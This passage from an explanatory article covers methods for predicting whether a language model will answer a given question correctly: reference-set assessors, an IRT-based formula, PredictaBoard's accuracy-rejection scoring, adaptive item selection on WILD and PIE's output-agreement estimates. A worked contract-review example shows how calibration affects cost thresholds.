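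The 2024 tests included no reasoning models, since the newest model in them was a version of GPT-4 from January of that year. Zhou and colleagues tested some reasoning models, using specific assessors based on demand ratings. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC was 0.853 on a random mix of questions but 0.710 when whole benchmarks were held out. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, were 0.882 and 0.826. The shortage of very hard questions may explain part of the difference, since o1 got 84 percent of the questions right.

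The single assessor for all models did about as well as separate ones, but it identified each model by name. Replacing the name with a success vector could let it cover new models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a description of the model might improve the results, but they leave this to future work.

They also tried a formula that needs no earlier models at all. It starts from the new model's ability on each of the 18 scales, defined roughly as the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. On each scale, the simplest IRT formula, with the question's demand in place of its difficulty, turns this ability into a probability p. They then combine the 18 values of p with a nineteenth number, g, for how easy the answer is to guess:

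S = [(p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

If r is 1, this is the ordinary average. A smaller r gives the lowest values more influence, which makes sense because a model that lacks one necessary ability will usually fail whatever its other strengths. For the values 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but r = 0.25 gives 0.35.

Of the three settings Zhou and colleagues report, r = 0.25 ranked questions best, with an average AUC of 0.757. Its calibration error was 0.106, about ten times that of the trained assessors on a random mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues measured the abilities and the AUC on the same collection of questions, so they did not test the formula on unfamiliar ones. The formula does not require similar earlier models, but measuring a new model's abilities takes many more answers from that model. Even their reduced collection for this purpose has 6,179 questions, about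 60 times as many as the 100-question reference set from 2024.

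## Deciding when the prediction is worth using

A 100-question reference set is attractive mainly because testing a new model on it takes little work. How much work it saves depends on the alternative and on who has to produce the earlier models' results. To act on the predicted probabilities, the user also needs more marked answers than the reference set supplies.

### How much testing it saves

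On KindsOfReasoning, each specific assessor used 26,270 of the new model's marked answers, about 263 times as many as the 100 used by the generic assessor. On HELM-Lite, the specific assessor used 3,000, 30 times as many as the generic assessor.

The figure of 263 exaggerates the saving, because specific assessors did about as well, except on arithmetic, when Pacchiardi and colleagues cut the assessors' training data to 3,000 answers. The fair saving, counting only training questions, is about 30-fold on KindsOfReasoning and 24-fold on HELM-Lite, where 2,400 of the 3,000 answers were for training. Validation questions add to the number of questions needed, but choosing between three classifiers probably doesn't take thousands of them.

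Even these figures may be too high. The "reference only" baseline is in effect a specific assessor trained on 100 answers, and on familiar questions it usually did no better than the generic assessor. The specific assessor trained on 3,000 answers did slightly better than the generic one on HELM-Lite. The specific assessor should therefore match the generic one at some number of answers between 100 and 3,000. The true reduction in answers needed is that number divided by 100, but the paper doesn't report the number.

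The generic assessor also needs results from earlier models. On KindsOfReasoning, the eight training models gave 168,128 answers in total, not counting validation. The generic assessor needs 2,900 fewer answers per new model than a specific assessor trained on 3,000, so it would have to be used on 58 new models to save as many answers as its training required. The earlier models need no extra testing only if someone has already published their results, as with HELM-Lite, or an organisation has tested them for another reason. Using fewer questions per earlier model might also reduce the number of answers needed, but Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the smaller training set only with specific assessors.

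The company that reads contracts is unlikely to find published results on questions like its own. Given how badly assessors did on unfamiliar questions, it would probably need to produce its own results. Its lawyers would have to write the correct reading of perhaps a few thousand contracts, and it would have to run several earlier models on them. A specific assessor needs the same answer key, so if a program can mark the models' answers against the key, the reference set saves computing costs but none of the lawyers' time. But it saves a great deal of time with each new model if a lawyer has to mark every answer by hand.

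The number of questions is also only a rough guide to the cost of running them. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that an average question from one difficult task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions.

### From a probability to a decision

Once the assessor has given a prompt a probability of success p, the user can accept the model's answer, refuse the request, pass it to a person or send it to another model. The choice depends on what each option costs. Suppose a lawyer charges $20 to read a contract and a misreading costs the company $200 on average. Accepting the model's reading has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200, so it is cheaper than the lawyer when

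(1 − p) × 200 < 20, or p > 0.9

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. (This ignores the small cost of running the model and assumes that the lawyer makes no mistakes.)

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Here is an invented assessor that ranks contracts well but is overconfident about most of them:

| Assessor's probability | Contracts | Read correctly | Actual success rate |
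|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 400 | 376 | 94% |
| 0.92 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The groups are in the right order, and the AUC of 0.81 is fairly good. With a threshold of 0.9, the company accepts 700 readings, of which 84 are wrong. The errors cost $16,800 and the lawyers charge $6,000 to read the other 300 contracts, for a total of $22,800. Paying lawyers to read all 1,000 contracts would have cost $20,000, so the company would have been better off without the model.

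With a threshold of 0.95, the company accepts only the first group. The 24 errors cost $4,800 and the lawyers $12,000, for a total of $16,800. Only the threshold has changed, not the assessor or its ranking.

To find the right threshold, the company has to check some of the new model's readings. The 100 reference answers aren't suitable for this because they are part of the assessor's input. If lawyers checked another 100 contracts from the group given 0.92, they would find about 80 correct readings, give or take 8, which is enough to rule out a success rate of 90 percent. Stricter limits on errors require more checking. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of accepted readings are wrong, the company needs to check 59 randomly chosen readings and find no errors, or check more if it finds any. It would have to repeat these checks for each new model, so it would realistically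 need a few hundred marked answers per model.

Sending each prompt to the most suitable model also requires comparing two models' probabilities on the same prompt, and the AUC for a single model does not measure how well that comparison works. If the probabilities for a strong new model are too low on every prompt, its AUC can still be perfect, but the company will keep sending contracts to an older, weaker model. Pacchiardi and colleagues promise in the introduction to their 2024 paper to study how well the generic assessor selects the best model for a task, but they report no such test.

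### Scoring a model and its assessor together

Being able to predict a model's mistakes can matter more than high average accuracy, so *PredictaBoard* scores each model together with an assessor. It ranks the test questions by the assessor's probability that the model will answer correctly, then rejects them starting with the lowest. The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. In the contract example, accuracy is 74.6 percent with nothing rejected, 80.7 percent after rejecting the 100 lowest-ranked contracts, 88 percent after 300 and 94 percent after 600.

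The curve shows the largest share of questions the user can accept while keeping errors within a chosen limit. The paper calls this share the "predictably valid region". In the example, the share is 90 percent of contracts if the company tolerates 20 percent errors, 40 percent if it tolerates 10 percent, and none if it tolerates 5 percent.

This score depends only on the order of the probabilities, so poor calibration does not lower it. The threshold is also chosen on the same marked questions used to measure the accuracy. A user has to choose the threshold before the questions are marked, so their accuracy would probably be somewhat lower.

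The published experiments used only specific assessors, each trained on one model's results on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The familiar test questions came from the rest of MMLU-Pro, and the unfamiliar ones came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The experiments therefore do not test the reference-set method directly. But they use the same OpenAI embeddings and types of classifier as the 2024 paper, and a generic assessor built from these parts would probably not do better, since it would have far fewer of the model's answers to use.

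Even on MMLU-Pro, most pairings had an AUC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. The table gives the largest share of questions that any of the 492 pairings could accept. The second column gives the share for a perfect assessor paired with a model that is right 75 percent of the time, about the accuracy of the best model on MMLU-Pro. A perfect assessor would accept every correct answer and then add wrong ones up to the error limit, so if 10 percent of accepted answers can be wrong, the share is 75 / 0.9 = 83.3 percent.

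| Errors tolerated | Perfect assessor, 75% accurate model | Best on MMLU-Pro | Best on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8% | 84.8% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 78.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

The best results on MMLU-Pro all came from GPT-4o. At an error tolerance of 20 percent, the assessor only had to raise accuracy from about 75 to 80 percent. At 10 percent, a user would have to send more than three quarters of the questions elsewhere, although GPT-4o would have answered most of them correctly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of hundreds of pairings, chosen by their results on the test questions.

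The best pairing depends on the acceptable error rate, so someone choosing a model this way should set that rate first. With a 20 percent limit, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o came first, with 84.8 percent of questions accepted, compared with 80.8 percent for the August version. With a 10 percent limit, the August version was ahead, with 22.2 percent accepted, compared with 19.2 percent for the May version.

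The drop on BIG-Bench Hard is partly due to a change of models, because GPT-4o had no results on that test. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is among the leading pairings on both tests. At 20 percent errors, its listed pairing on MMLU-Pro accepted 23.2 percent of questions, and the better of its two on BIG-Bench Hard accepted 11.1 percent. The comparison is rough because those pairings used different embeddings, but it suggests that the loss on unfamiliar questions is real. Most of the leading assessors on BIG-Bench Hard used simple word vectors, while OpenAI's embeddings led on MMLU-Pro. The 2024 experiments showed a similar pattern.

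*PredictaBoard* also evaluates the predicted probabilities with Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score on which a perfect assessor gets 1 and always predicting the model's average accuracy gets 0. The best pairings reached only about 0.15. XGBoost did worse than logistic regression, which the paper describes as a sign of poor calibration. Most of the winning predictors in 2024 used XGBoost, so anyone using the same method will probably need to recalibrate the probabilities.

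### If average scores are enough

Some users only need to know how well a new model will do on average across many tasks, for example to draw up a shortlist. Krumdick and colleagues can estimate this from far fewer than 100 questions. They assembled the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), in which 65 models answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They fitted an IRT model with one general ability that matters for every question and a few narrower ones.

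Instead of giving every model the same reference set, they choose each question in the light of the model's previous answers. In IRT with a single ability, the information a question gives about that ability is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the current estimate of the probability of a right answer and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when P is 0.95, so a question that the model will almost certainly get right is hardly worth asking. With several abilities, the method picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions on the target tasks.

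In each of 20 trials, Krumdick and colleagues fitted the method to 55 models and treated the other ten as new. After 16 questions, the estimated scores on 112 held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. Choosing questions by their value divided by the number of tokens they were expected to use (tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write, and that developers charge for) cut the total needed to get below 7 points from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. Picking the questions expected to use the fewest tokens, regardless of their value, did much worse.

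An error of 7 points is large for a single task. If a model's true score is 80 percent, its average score on 20 random questions from the task will also be off by about 7 points, and computing it doesn't require earlier models or IRT. The method's advantage is that it uses the same 16 questions for all 112 tasks.

The held-out tasks were new only to the model being tested, because the earlier models had already answered their questions. Like *tinyBenchmarks*, the method therefore can't be used for questions about a contract that no model has been tested on. Krumdick and colleagues also split the models at random, so their tests seldom included a new model better than all the earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* identifies this as the hard case.

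Their main analysis leaves out reasoning models because these cost more to run and have extra settings, such as how long to reason. In a small check on 16 tasks, they found no significant loss of accuracy when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reasoning. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one model.

### If the model can be run first

The contract company loses little by running the model before deciding whether to trust it, because a misreading does no harm until someone acts on it. It can then use evidence from the answers themselves. *PIE* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) does this for long outputs such as summaries, translations and computer code. It predicts a quality score, usually between 0 and 1, instead of right or wrong, and gives a range that should contain the true score 95 percent of the time.

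In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, Hsu and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 11B three times on each prompt, measured how closely the three outputs agreed, and also asked the model how confident it was. They trained a simple regression on marked examples to predict the score from either signal. Using more than about 16 marked examples per task hardly reduced the error.

The typical error (root mean square) was 0.14 with the best measure of agreement and 0.15 with stated confidence. Asking the model to predict the score directly, with up to 16 marked examples in the prompt, gave errors of 0.22 or more. The average of 0.14 makes the task look easier than it is, because some scores hardly vary. The error was only 0.02 for the fluency of summaries, for example, but 0.36 for the correctness of function calls (instructions that let a model operate other software).

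The advantage of agreement between outputs over stated confidence was much clearer in the ranges. The 95 percent ranges contained the true score about 79 percent of the time with the best measure of agreement, but only 6 to 16 percent of the time with stated confidence. A company that treated the lower end of such a range as a guarantee would often be disappointed, so it would have to check the ranges on its own contracts, just as it would check an assessor's probabilities.

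Comparing repeated answers needs no results from earlier models, so it is attractive for a model unlike any before it, although Hsu and colleagues tested agreement only on Llama. However, it requires extra runs for every prompt. Producing three outputs instead of one for 10,000 contracts takes 20,000 extra runs, while the reference set takes 100 runs per model, regardless of the number of contracts. For a few hundred contracts, comparing repeated answers is probably easier to start with. An assessor makes more sense for large volumes, or for avoiding running an expensive model on prompts it will probably get wrong.
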